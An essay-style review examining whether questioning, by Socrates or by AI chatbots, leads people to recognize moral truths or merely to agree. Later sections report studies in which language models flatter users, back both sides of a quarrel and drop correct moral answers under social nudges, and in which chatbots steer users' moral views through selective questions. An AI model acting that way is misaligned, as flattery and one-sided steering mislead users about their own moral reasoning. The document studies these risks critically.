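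Small changes could add up over many conversations, as Socrates hoped when he told Callicles that they should go over the same questions often. Whether they do depends on how long each change lasts. Suppose every conversation takes five points off someone's confidence in a false belief. If nothing fades, ten conversations take off fifty points. If half of the accumulated change fades before the next conversation, the total will never reach ten points, however many conversations there are. The change in Horne and colleagues' experiments was still present after six hours, which is some evidence that it can last, but Rehren and Blunden knew of no research that could show whether moral beliefs changed by reasoning typically stay changed.

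### Reasons against a decision

Socrates sometimes gives people reasons instead of drawing out a contradiction. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. Participants then examined reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and decided again. The reasons seldom reversed a decision. *Imaginative Thought*, an article on how imagining alternatives affects moral judgement, likewise describes most people as resistant to changing their moral judgements when they hear opposing reasons.

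Horne and colleagues suggest that a counterexample may succeed where reasons fail because people can dismiss evidence from somebody else or interpret it to suit themselves. They mention research in which people read evidence against their views on the death penalty and came away with more extreme views than before. The organ case instead brought out people's own judgement, as Socrates' rule about sincere answers is meant to do, and gave them no new evidence.

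The explanation is plausible, but these experiments can't confirm it, because they measured different things. Horne and colleagues recorded how strongly people agreed with a principle, and Stanley and colleagues recorded which of two options they chose. Someone whose confidence in an option falls from 90% to 60% has changed his mind a good deal but will still choose it. Standing by a decision may also be sensible, because a person who had already considered the main reasons on both sides learns little when a psychologist shows them to him.

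Some people keep a moral judgement even when they can't give any reason for it. Jonathan Haidt, who made this famous, called it *moral dumbfounding*. The usual examples are acts that break a taboo but apparently harm nobody, such as incest between consenting adults who keep it secret. Studies of moral dumbfounding resemble a cross-examination. In *Just wrong?*, a 2023 study of people outside the West, participants rate how wrong the act is and then read three counterarguments, each attacking a common justification for condemning it. After each one, they say whether they still think the act is wrong and whether they have a reason. At the end they can choose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

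This answer is a kind of aporia, but people keep their moral judgement anyway. Haidt concluded from cases like these that people usually judge by intuition and construct their reasons afterwards. If he is right, Socrates' questions mostly test those reasons and not the intuition behind the judgement.

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) disagree in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*. They found that people judged such acts more severely when their attention was drawn to the harm that might have resulted. Many people were therefore responding to at least one reason, the risk of harm, whether or not they could defend it. A man who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done something wrong, and a participant may feel the same way about the incest without being able to explain why. The counterarguments will then seem to have refuted him, when he has only failed to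 explain himself. Laches similarly complained that he thought he knew what courage was but could not put it into words.

But a person in this position hasn't shown that he recognizes a moral truth either. He may be responding to a good reason without seeing that it is one, or he may be disgusted and looking for an excuse. A questioner could test this by asking whether he would still object if he were certain no harm was possible. If he says he would, the risk of harm can't be his only reason.

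Experiments on reflection have also given mixed results. According to PsyPost, Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski found that people became more sensitive to moral norms when they thought about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought of, so it isn't clear what caused the change. Rehren and Blunden cite a systematic review in which most experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection found no significant effect on moral judgement. Nearly 80% of the studies in a review of this kind of research used dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, and people may reason differently about promises or slavery.

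A question can also change a moral judgement without supplying a reason. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of an airline passenger who doesn't want to sit next to a Muslim and tells the stewardess to move that person to another seat. Most people will find this unacceptable, but people can come to judge an immoral act less harshly after they imagine circumstances in which it would have been moral. A questioner could ask, "Can you think of a situation where it would be all right to have another passenger moved?" Someone might answer that it would be all right if the other passenger had been threatening him. But the man in the example wasn't threatened, so the answer is no reason to think better of him, and someone who does so has been led by the question.

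People can misjudge whether their moral views have changed. In a 2024 study, *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, some participants considered a moral belief as a bare claim and others considered it as a decision in a complicated practical situation. The second group reported more change in their attitudes, but the two groups made similar moral judgements. The researchers suggest that thoughtless support may have become better informed, an improvement the ratings would have missed. People who have just worked through a hard case may also expect to have learned something from it. Someone who tells Socrates that he now sees a matter differently could be right, or could be assuming that he learned something from the questioning.

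### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

The rule "say what you believe" assumes that people know their beliefs well enough to notice when someone attributes the opposite view to them. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested this assumption with a magic trick.

Researchers stopped 160 people in a park to fill in a survey on a clipboard. Half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The scale ran from 1, "completely disagree", to 9, "completely agree". Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back and came away, uncovering opposite statements beneath it but leaving their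 ratings in place. A participant who had agreed that e-mail surveillance should be forbidden would turn back to find that she had apparently agreed it should be permitted.

The researchers asked each person to read aloud and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed. Participants did not notice most of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Three judges read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers the trick had reversed. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

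These people seem to have had real opinions to reverse. Hall and colleagues excluded neutral answers, and the ratings that people failed to correct were on average more than two points from the middle of the scale, so the trick moved them by 4.4 points. People noticed more of the reversals when they had felt strongly, but they still missed 31% of those made to answers at the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral views in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

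Some of the "opposite" statements weren't strictly opposites. One said that being moral means following society's rules rather than weighing consequences, and its reversal said that it means weighing consequences regardless of the rules. Someone who thinks morality is a matter of conscience could consistently disagree with both. But this can't explain much of the result, because people were about equally likely to accept each reversal, including the one about e-mail, where the two statements do conflict.

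People's trust in the survey form better explains some of the cases. If you see your own mark next to a statement, you have good evidence that you agreed with it a few minutes ago. But most people have ticked the wrong box at some time, and those who noticed a reversal usually said they must have misread the question. Hall and colleagues told everyone that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed odd, with stronger and stronger hints, and counted a reversal as detected if the person claimed to have felt that something was wrong with it. So embarrassment probably didn't keep many people quiet. Trust in the form explains why a participant accepted the answer, but not why she didn't find it a strange thing to have said.

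Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half the population has no real moral attitudes, or that surveys are worthless. They suggest that some of this flexibility may be healthy, because the issues are complicated and someone who is certain about all of them may not have thought hard. A woman who sees value in both privacy and security could honestly argue for either, since she would have reasons for both but no settled conclusion.

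Socrates' rule still keeps out lies, jokes and opinions that the interlocutor is only trying out. But it can't ensure that he believed his answer before he heard the question, or that he would have given it if Socrates had asked about the opposite claim. The elenchus needs a person to hold several answers at the same time. If one of them came from how Socrates worded the question, the contradiction may disappear when he words it differently. Socrates also likes to remind people of what they agreed to earlier, and Hall and colleagues' participants went wrong when they looked back at their own answers.

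These results are less of a problem for Benson, who thinks the elenchus only exposes ignorance. Someone who will sincerely defend either surveillance or its prohibition, depending on what he thinks he said earlier, doesn't know which is right. We can fairly conclude this even though neither answer was fully his own view.

The experiment also suggests that being able to explain a moral view is a weaker sign of having recognized its truth than it seemed. The man with the cracked ladder could explain his reason to somebody else, which seemed to show that he wasn't merely going along with his friend. But many of the people in the park gave coherent explanations for views they had rejected minutes before. People can find reasons for a view without having accepted it for those reasons.

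The researchers told everyone about the trick at the end, so they couldn't find out whether anyone would have kept the reversed view. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) write in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated the effect, known as *choice blindness*, in a variety of areas. They add that people who receive an option they didn't choose sometimes like it more right afterwards. If moral views work the same way, a person who defends a view by mistake may begin to hold it.

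### The feeling of suddenly seeing the answer

People who change their minds under questioning often say that something suddenly became clear. Psychologists call this an insight or "aha" moment and have studied it mainly with puzzles.

Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016), in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*, ran four experiments with verbal and visual puzzles. According to Scientific American, college students tried to solve each puzzle within a time limit, then reported whether the answer had come to them suddenly or they had worked it out step by step. Sudden answers were more often correct in all four experiments. Big Think's *'A-ha!' Moments vs. Analysis* gives accuracy rates of 93.7% for sudden answers and 78.3% for the others, with 15 seconds allowed for each puzzle.

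Salvi and colleagues think this is because an insight reaches consciousness only when the mind has finished solving the problem, whereas a person working step by step can run short of time and guess. In support of this, a larger share of people's errors were wrong answers rather than missing ones when they worked step by step than when they relied on insight. If this explanation is right, the time limit partly explains the difference, and careful reasoning might do better in a conversation where nobody has to answer within 15 seconds.

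Sudden answers can be correct more often than other answers and still be wrong most of the time. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* (2021) tested over 400 people on three kinds of word puzzle where the answer has to fit several clues. Sudden answers were correct more often than other answers on all three. About 63% of the sudden answers were right on two kinds of puzzle, but only 38% were right on the third.

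The timing of the feeling may matter too. The psychologist Janet Metcalfe had earlier found that people who suddenly feel close to a solution are often about to give a wrong one. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* (2016) suggests that her findings differ from Salvi's because she asked people how close they felt before they had an answer, whereas Salvi asked about the experience afterwards. Meno's slave was also confident in his first guess, which was wrong.

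Experimenters can deliberately produce false insights. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* (2022) first exposed people to words on a common theme, then showed them anagrams that looked like another word on that theme but actually spelled something else. People often saw the expected word and had an aha moment about a wrong answer. These false insights felt weaker than true ones on average, so the feeling still carried some information about whether an answer was right. But a questioner, like the experimenter, chooses the theme. Omar's friend could talk about severed fingers and afternoons of pain until "do whatever prevents the most harm" came to Omar in a flash.

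An aha moment can make even an unrelated claim seem truer. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) gave 300 people statements with one word scrambled. Warren (2019), in *Eureka moments have a "dark side"*, quotes the example "The Cocos Islands are part of idnionsea". Participants had 20 seconds to unscramble the word, then reported whether they had had an aha moment and rated how true the statement was. Half of the 26 statements were false, including this one, since the islands belong to Australia. People solved about 60% of the anagrams. They rated both true and false statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, and truer still when the solution came with an aha moment, even though unscrambling a word like "Indonesia" is no evidence about who owns the Cocos Islands.

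Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated the experiment with claims that, unlike statements about islands, can't be looked up or easily proved, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion" and "It is useless to pursue justice". On a scale from 1 to 12, the first group of 1,500 people gave claims an average of 7.2 when they had an aha moment and 6.4 when they didn't. The result held up in a second group of 1,500. The effect was small in both groups, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

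In this comparison, people's existing beliefs may be causing their aha moments. A person who already thinks free will is an illusion may find the scrambled word more easily and have an aha moment when it completes a sentence he agrees with. In a further experiment, some people solved the anagram first, without the claim, and saw the claim ten seconds later. Aha moments made no difference to their ratings. The researchers take this to show that the feeling fades or has to coincide with the claim, but the result also fits the idea that belief causes the aha moment, because a claim that people haven't seen can't help them solve an anagram.

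The researchers also assigned people at random to solve the anagram either inside the claim or before it. Those who solved it inside the claim rated the claims about a point higher overall. Prior beliefs can't easily explain this difference, though its exact size is uncertain because the researchers had to exclude so many participants. Making someone work out the last word of a sentence seems to make the sentence more believable, and Socrates often lets the other person complete the thought.

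Laukkonen and colleagues suspect that people use the feeling of insight as a shortcut for judging ideas. On their account, an idea feels right when it agrees with what a person has already learned, so the feeling is useful to anyone whose earlier learning was sound. It would mislead someone whose beliefs are distorted in the way Gentzler feared. Meno might have had this feeling at the suggestion that slaves have a virtue of their own, because it explained much of what he had seen and been taught.

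Insight may also make a new idea feel like an old one. Laukkonen and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who solved an anagram with an aha moment claimed to have seen the word on an earlier list when they hadn't. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* suggests that people mistake the aha feeling for a sign of memory. This bears on the appeal of Plato's doctrine of recollection. A person who finally grasps why he should keep a promise may say he has known it all along. Perhaps he has, but he might feel the same way about an idea that was new to him.

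Researchers learned that insights about puzzles tend to be right by checking them against known answers. The students who repeated Socrates' geometry lesson could be graded the same way. Nobody has a list of answers for ethics, so a psychologist who wanted to measure how often moral insights are correct would first have to decide which moral claims are true, as Vlastos's Socrates would have had to. Moral insights may be as reliable as insights about anagrams, but the accuracy of anagram insights gives us little reason to think so.

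The man with the ladder may therefore be sincere, explain himself well and feel that he has suddenly understood, and still have agreed only because of how his friend asked the questions.

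## What do AI systems do to people's moral views by questioning them?

AI systems can change people's moral views in conversation, and in one experiment the change lasted at least two weeks. The role of questions is less clear, because experimenters have often had chatbots give advice or try to persuade people. Several philosophers have proposed AI systems that would mainly ask questions, so that people reach moral conclusions for themselves. Such a system could still lead people by choosing what to ask them. It would probably also have moral leanings, and researchers have found that language models' moral verdicts change easily with wording and social pressure.

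### The Socratic assistant

In 2020, the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI assistant that would question people about their moral judgements and leave the decisions to them. Other philosophers had imagined a machine that works out what is right and tells people to do it, or one that asks users to rank their values and then recommends whatever fits those values best. Lara and Deckers thought even the second machine would leave its users with too little to do. Once they had ranked their values, they could only accept or reject the advice, and if the machine broke down, they might decide no better than before.

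With their assistant, the user always proposes an answer first. The assistant then tests it with questions such as these:

- Why do you think so, and do you have a further reason?
- What do you mean by this word, and do you know its other meanings?
- Do you realize that these two claims contradict each other?
- Do you realize that this claim has no scientific support?
- Do you know that few people share this value?
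- Are you in a fit state to decide something important?

The assistant would let the user make the final judgement, and it wouldn't start from a built-in list of values or favour one ethical theory. Suppose the man who cracked his neighbour's ladder says he doesn't need to mention it. The assistant might ask whether he knows how much weight a cracked rung can bear, and whether he would say the same about a borrowed car with bad brakes, but it wouldn't tell him to admit the damage.

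Some of these questions are really statements. Asking a man whether he realizes that his claim has no scientific support tells him that it has none, much as Socrates told the slave about the diagonal by asking whether it cut the square in half. This does little harm if he can look up the facts. The question about shared values is more worrying. Hearing that most people disagree gives him a reason to reconsider, but it could also just embarrass him into giving way, as Callicles thought had happened to Polus.

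Lara developed the idea in 2021 under the name SocrAI. He wanted the system to be neutral about what is right but to insist on accurate facts, precise words and valid arguments. He also wanted it to help users imagine how other people think and feel. He considers this neutral because someone, such as a swindler, can be very good at working out what another person feels without wanting to help him. But most people who picture the neighbour climbing the ladder will already feel some pressure to tell him about the rung.

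Lara wants SocrAI to resemble the Socrates of the *Theaetetus*, who compares himself to a midwife, rather than the Socrates of the early dialogues, who professes ignorance, argues for doctrines of his own and makes people hostile. He thinks people will be less afraid of being led to a hidden doctrine if the machine has none, though he expects many to find the process confusing and unpleasant anyway.

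He also suggests that SocrAI could learn from experience which tactics work. It might learn that people become more precise if it leaves a mistake uncorrected and follows their argument to the end, as Socrates often does. But a system that learns from results needs a measure of success. If its designers counted every withdrawn claim as a success, they would have to count the refutation of Polus as one, and the system could learn whatever tricks make people back down.

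Lara and Deckers expected people to trust an AI questioner more than a human one, and to take pride in conclusions they had reached themselves. They saw both as advantages. This would be true if the questions were good, but trust and pride would also make mistakes caused by misleading questions harder to correct.

Nobody had developed SocrAI commercially when one of its supporters discussed it in Nautilus' *Can AI help us be better people?* But anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to play a similar role, so it matters whether the idea is sound.

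### Whether a questioner can be neutral

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, agree that people should do their own moral thinking, but doubt that a neutral machine would help them much. They object that Socrates was a philosopher with a point of view and "not a neutral librarian". They also describe a dilemma for AI assistants in general. If an assistant only helps people apply the values they already have, it can't improve them very much. If it steers them towards particular values, anyone who doesn't share those values can only obey it or carry on as before.

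Michał Klincewicz had earlier raised a related objection that someone with bad values might use a neutral assistant to become more consistently wrong. Volkman and Gabriels think this is easy to overstate, since clearer thinking and better information correct many moral mistakes. They concede that these won't help someone whose values are wrong from the start.

Meno could be such a person, since his opinions about slavery may have been consistent. SocrAI would have to tell him that most people in his society agreed with him. If it asked him to imagine a slave's point of view, he might imagine it quite accurately and conclude only that being a slave is miserable, which he could have said already.

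Volkman and Gabriels also argue that nobody could check whether a machine gave the right moral answers without already knowing them. This resembles Meno's last question, how anyone could tell that he had found what he was looking for. *Limitations of Computational Morality* raises a similar doubt about "artificial moral experts", because their supporters assume that moral expertise exists and that a machine could have it. The objection is weaker against a machine that asks questions. A user can't easily check a verdict about Nora's promise, but if asked whether Sam has already hired the van, Nora can see for herself that she hadn't considered it.

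As a remedy, Volkman and Gabriels propose a group of AI mentors with different outlooks, such as virtual versions of Socrates, Confucius and Epictetus (an ancient Stoic philosopher). The mentors would argue with one another and with the user, who would remain in charge. Volkman and Gabriels compare the system to a library. They would judge its success as teachers judge philosophy students, by how clearly, cogently and sensitively the user comes to discuss moral questions.

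This would partly solve Nora's problem, that her answer could depend on which friend questioned her. With one mentor for each view, she would face both sets of questions. She might still favour whichever mentor spoke first, or choose the one she liked. The mentors might also share a blind spot, particularly if their designers built them all from the same language model.

Better discussion may not bring a person closer to an answer. Volkman and Gabriels admit that a bewildering range of perspectives might make moral improvement harder. Clitophon, for example, had heard several answers about justice, and they hadn't helped him.

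### An AI modelled on a philosophy tutor

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) takes philosophy tutors as a model for AI systems that help people make decisions. A good tutor makes sure that students know the main positions on a subject and have faced its most important questions, and doesn't let them parrot an opinion or hold one dogmatically. Tutors have their own views but usually try not to impose them, and a beginner may never find out what those views are.

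Koralus wants to explain how a change of mind can come from outside and still be a person's own. In his example from introductory courses, a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks about someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the correct time. Most students decide that this person doesn't know the time, although he has a true belief and a good reason for it, so they give up the definition. Koralus thinks the new view belongs to the student no matter who raised the question, because the student reached it by his own judgment.

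He adds that a question's form doesn't guarantee that it will help, since "the sophist can superficially resemble the philosopher". He judges a question by whether it moves the person towards what he calls *erotetic equilibrium* ("erotetic" means "about questions"). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if they would keep it whichever of an appropriate range of questions they took up. They don't have to go through all the questions in advance, which would take forever, but they have to respond when one comes up.

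Someone ordering dinner in a hurry, for instance, picks fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. If he stopped to think about his health and the delivery time, he would choose the same thing. Then the delivery service asks whether he has seen today's most popular dish. He worries about missing out and orders it instead. The question contained nothing false, but it led him to replace a choice he would have endorsed on reflection with one he wouldn't.

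On this account, guided agreement is assent without equilibrium, because different questions would have led to the opposite answer. An assistant that aimed at equilibrium would have to ask Nora the other friend's questions before treating her mind as settled. This is a better aim than getting her to agree, but it doesn't guarantee truth, because Nora and Omar could both answer every question and still disagree about promises. Koralus accepts this. A tutor and a student often disagree at the end of a course, and he thinks both may have gained from it.

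The difficulty is deciding which questions are appropriate. Koralus leaves this to truth-seeking communities, whose sense of which questions matter develops over time. Scientists, for example, don't have to rule out a demon that deceives their senses. This works well when a community asks the right questions, but Meno's contemporaries may seldom have asked whether anyone should own slaves. An opinion in favour of slavery could then have been in equilibrium with every question they thought worth raising.

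A tutor's own view also affects which questions come up. Koralus says that at a minimum, the tutor will raise the questions that the tutor thinks his own view answers best. The student can answer them differently, which is a safeguard, but it would be a stronger one if the student also heard the questions that the tutor's view answers poorly.

Koralus points to another danger in systems that tailor their influence to each user. People can object together to a warning that a government puts on every bottle of a sugary drink, but if an AI system gives everyone a different message, nobody knows what the others have received. The same is true of questions. Callicles could complain about the argument against Polus because he heard Socrates make it, but when someone talks to a chatbot alone, no one else is there to object.

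### Experiments on advice and persuasion

Koralus thinks AI systems may soon be able to support people's thinking in this way. He cites an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which dialogues with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. This is encouraging evidence that people listen to a machine. But the researchers wanted to reduce those beliefs, and a good tutor isn't supposed to steer people toward a chosen conclusion. Participants could also check claims about a conspiracy against the facts, which isn't always possible for claims about right and wrong.

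*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument. People in the experiment read a transcript of advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some transcripts included an argument and others didn't. The researchers told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others only that it came from a moral adviser. They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice.

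People can't learn why an act is wrong from advice that gives no reasons, but they may still follow it. So when people change their minds after an AI gives reasons for its verdict, the verdict alone may have persuaded them. Questioning can have the same problem, because questions often reveal a verdict. For example, "Would you really kill a man to save five strangers?" offers no advice, but it clearly implies that the answer should be no.

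*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether the influence lasts. Participants talked aloud with a chatbot in Chinese, in front of an experimenter who couldn't understand it, so that they wouldn't worry about what he thought of them. Two weeks later, the researchers emailed them a link to a follow-up. As the title reports, the changes in their moral values lasted. This is a much longer test than the one for the organ-transplant case, which still affected people's principles after six hours.

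*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) comes closer to the situation of Nora's two friends. In its first study, 124 people judged a set of moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers assigned each of them to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two language models, one with a duty-based outlook and the other with a utilitarian one. Two weeks after that, the participants judged the original set again, alone, so they had nobody to please. The researchers conclude that the models reshaped people's morality. If a person's later judgements depend on which model he talked to, some people may have ended up further from the truth, but the experiment can't show which ones.

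Measuring the effect of questions would require comparing a chatbot that only asks questions with one that argues for the same conclusion. The experiment on ChatGPT's advice compared advice with and without reasons, and the study of the two programmed models compared moral outlooks, so neither measures this effect. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) did vary the kind of dialogue. Participants argued about politics with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, some of them for a side they disagreed with, and in one version the chatbot kept trying to win. The design of the dialogue affected how people felt about their political opponents. A questioning chatbot and a debating one could therefore plausibly have different effects on moral views too, though liking opponents more is different from seeing that they are right.

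A questioner can be very persuasive without saying anything false. Suppose Nora is at 50% on whether she should keep a promise, and ten considerations bear on the question, five for and five against, each strong enough to double the odds for its side. If she weighs all ten, she stays at 50%. If a chatbot asks her fair questions about only the five that favour keeping it, her odds rise to 32 to 1, or 97%. Nora could protect herself by asking what the chatbot had left out, but she would first have to suspect an omission, which is less likely if she thinks she reached the conclusion alone.

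Warnings may help people resist persuasion by AI. In the studies reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants read a general warning before a language model tried to change their opinions. In one study, others also read about that model's motives. According to the paper's title, the intervention helped. A Socratic assistant could give a similar warning by telling users which view it leans towards. Ideally, the warning would make users harder to mislead without making them harder to correct, because a person who resists every question is no better at recognizing the truth than one who gives in to all of them.

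It isn't obvious how to judge an AI's effect on people's moral views without knowing which views are correct. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a partial solution by comparing how people's attitudes change after talking to an AI with how attitudes changed in deliberative polls, in which groups of citizens discuss the same policy proposals. If both kinds of conversation move people in the same direction, the AI's influence looks more like that of a good discussion. A control group chatted with an AI about travel, partly because half of the topics concerned AI chatbots, and merely using one might teach people something relevant. This method doesn't require a list of right answers, but it assumes that citizens who deliberate tend to improve their views, which might not have been true of Athenians deliberating about slavery.

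### The questioner's own moral views

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) mentions research in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's. Ratings like these measure how convincing the reasoning sounds, and a language model may have learned to sound principled.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that this has happened. They gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and used another model to sort more than 600 responses by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at the lowest stages, to rules and social order at stage 4, and to abstract principles at stages 5 and 6. About half of human adults' reasoning is at stage 4 and only a fifth is higher, but 86%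 of the models' responses were at stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and add that some models justified their choices with high principles but made choices more typical of lower stages.

The last finding is less damaging than it sounds, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can make the same choice for reasons at any stage. A man may refuse to steal a drug because he fears prison or because he respects other people's rights. It also isn't clear why a model should reason at the same stages as an average adult. But the language of a response is evidently a poor guide to how the model made its choice, so a chatbot's thoughtful questions don't show that it has thought about the matter.

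A better test is whether a model's verdicts change for good reasons. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule, then changed the details. One version spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, another vividly described a victim's suffering, and a third replaced strangers with family. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose breaking the rule. A survey of 132 people found similar shifts, of 8 to 12 points.

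Such shifts aren't necessarily mistakes. Many people think that a parent may do for a child what he shouldn't do for a stranger. But people responded most strongly when the victim was family, while most of the models responded most strongly to consequences. If a model asks about the factors that affect its own verdict, it may question Nora more about how much good she could do than about what she owes Sam.

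Other shifts are harder to defend because the facts stay the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 real quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used four models to assign blame, then rewrote each story without changing the conflict.

Small edits to the stories, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, since the models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when they were given the same story again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. A narrator received more blame if he mentioned that other people blamed him, and often if he insisted that he had done nothing wrong. Most of the changes came in ambiguous cases, especially when the model had at first blamed nobody.

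The format of the request mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three formats, which differed in where the instructions appeared, whether the model explained itself before giving a verdict, and whether it received instructions at all. Only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same in all three. This figure probably overstates the instability, because without instructions the models wrote ordinary advice, which another model then sorted into categories. Two people who sorted a sample of this advice agreed only 66.1% of the time. But even between the formats with instructions, verdicts matched in only 67.6% of cases.

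These results also give some support to the Socratic assistant. The models had to judge each story without asking about anything the narrator had left out. A change in point of view may have led them to guess differently about the missing facts. A model that first asked what the other person had said, or whether this had happened before, would have less to guess. Researchers could easily test whether its verdicts would then be steadier.

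### When the user leads the questioner

A chatbot can also agree with people instead of questioning them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who described quarrels from the same forum to models from each side's perspective and found that the models supported both sides in nearly half of the cases. The man who cracked the ladder might describe a bit of wear on an old ladder and be told that he had done nothing wrong. His neighbour might describe a borrower who damaged his property and said nothing, and be told that he was right to be angry. Both would then have less reason to reconsider, and neither would know that the chatbot had supported the other.

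Questions can flatter people, just as statements can. The man's second friend gave him excuses in the form of questions, such as whether the ladder wasn't old anyway. A chatbot that learned to ask the questions its users like to hear would do the same, and the man could come away believing he had examined his conscience.

An assistant that doesn't want to flatter has to resist pressure from its user when he is wrong and give way when he is right. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models can tell the difference. They asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers each, then asked again after adding that experts, or most people, favoured one of the answers. These additions, which they call nudges, contained no argument. A helpful nudge pointed to the answer that the test counted as correct, and a misleading nudge pointed to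 the other one. With strongly worded nudges, the averages were as follows:

| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any nudge | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a helpful nudge | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct answers abandoned after a misleading nudge | 31.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, the models were more likely to follow a nudge towards the correct answer than one away from it, but on moral questions the direction made almost no difference. More capable models resisted misleading nudges better on factual questions but not on moral ones. Asking the models to reason step by step made them follow more nudges of both kinds, and asking them to ignore other people's opinions made them follow fewer of both.

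The first row of the table suggests a simpler explanation than Kim and Flanigan give. On the moral questions, the models did no better than guessing between two possible answers, which would be right half the time. A model that can't identify which answer the test counts as correct can't tell a helpful nudge from a misleading one, and will follow both equally often. The results may therefore have arisen because the models couldn't identify the correct answers, or because the questions were badly suited to them, rather than because they handle pressure worse in ethics.

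Uncertainty doesn't fully explain why the models changed their answers. Even when they were highly confident of an answer that the test counted as correct, misleading nudges changed it 41.2% of the time on moral questions, compared with 19.3% on factual ones. GPT-4o changed 13.1% of its correct moral answers, compared with 68.2% for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Stronger models released since then may do better.

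A questioner can notice that someone's beliefs conflict without having correct moral views, but it needs some idea of which belief looks doubtful to choose its next question. Suppose the man with the ladder tells a chatbot that everyone he knows would have kept quiet. If this changes the chatbot's verdict, it may stop asking about the neighbour's safety and start asking how old the ladder was. The man would then be answering questions that his own remark had prompted, and he could mistake the result for an independent check on his opinion.

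## How could recognition be told apart from agreement with an AI?

Researchers could distinguish recognition from agreement with an AI, though imperfectly, by testing what a person can do with a moral claim after the conversation. Someone who has seen for themselves why the claim is true should be able to explain the reason without help, apply it to a new case, still hold the view weeks later, and maintain it when a skilled questioner leads them toward the opposite view. A person could do all of this and still be wrong. To find out how well these tests work, researchers would have to lead some people toward a claim and others toward its denial, and see which view survives the tests.

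### What each test would show

Suppose the man who cracked his neighbour's ladder has talked to a chatbot and now says he must mention the damage. Someone else should test him, preferably a person who doesn't know which answer the chatbot led him towards, since a tester who hopes for a particular answer may hint at it.

The tester first asks the man why he must mention it, without suggesting an answer. This tests whether he can explain the claim in his own words, one of six abilities that make up moral understanding according to *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013). The others are following someone else's explanation, drawing the conclusion from the reason, supplying the reason for the conclusion, and doing each of the last two in a similar case. If he says that his neighbour will put his weight on that rung, he at least has a reason available. But he may be repeating the chatbot's words, and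 the people whom Hall and colleagues tricked gave coherent reasons for the opposite of their own answers. Failing to give a reason isn't conclusive either, because people can often see more than they can put into words.

The tester then gives him a new case, in which a colleague lends him a bicycle and he notices that a brake cable is fraying, though he did nothing to cause it. If he grasped that the neighbour would trust the ladder, he should see that the colleague will trust the brakes. If he learned only that people should own up to damage they cause, he will probably think he doesn't need to mention the cable. The tester also needs cases where the reason doesn't apply, such as one in which the neighbour was watching when the rung cracked. With four yes-or-no cases, someone who guesses has a one in sixteen chance of answering them all as the reason requires.

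A person could pass both tests and still not fully understand. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who can explain why it would be wrong to buy the rights to a medicine and raise its price beyond the reach of patients. He doesn't count this as a reason against doing it, and concludes that he should do it because it will make the most money. Dishaw argues that his failing is partly a failure of understanding, and not just a lack of concern, by comparing him with a weak-willed manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but does it anyway. The first manager never reaches that conclusion. The tester should therefore ask the man with the ladder what he ought to do now, as well as whether silence would be wrong. Watching whether he tells his neighbour is less informative, since he might see that he should and lose his nerve.

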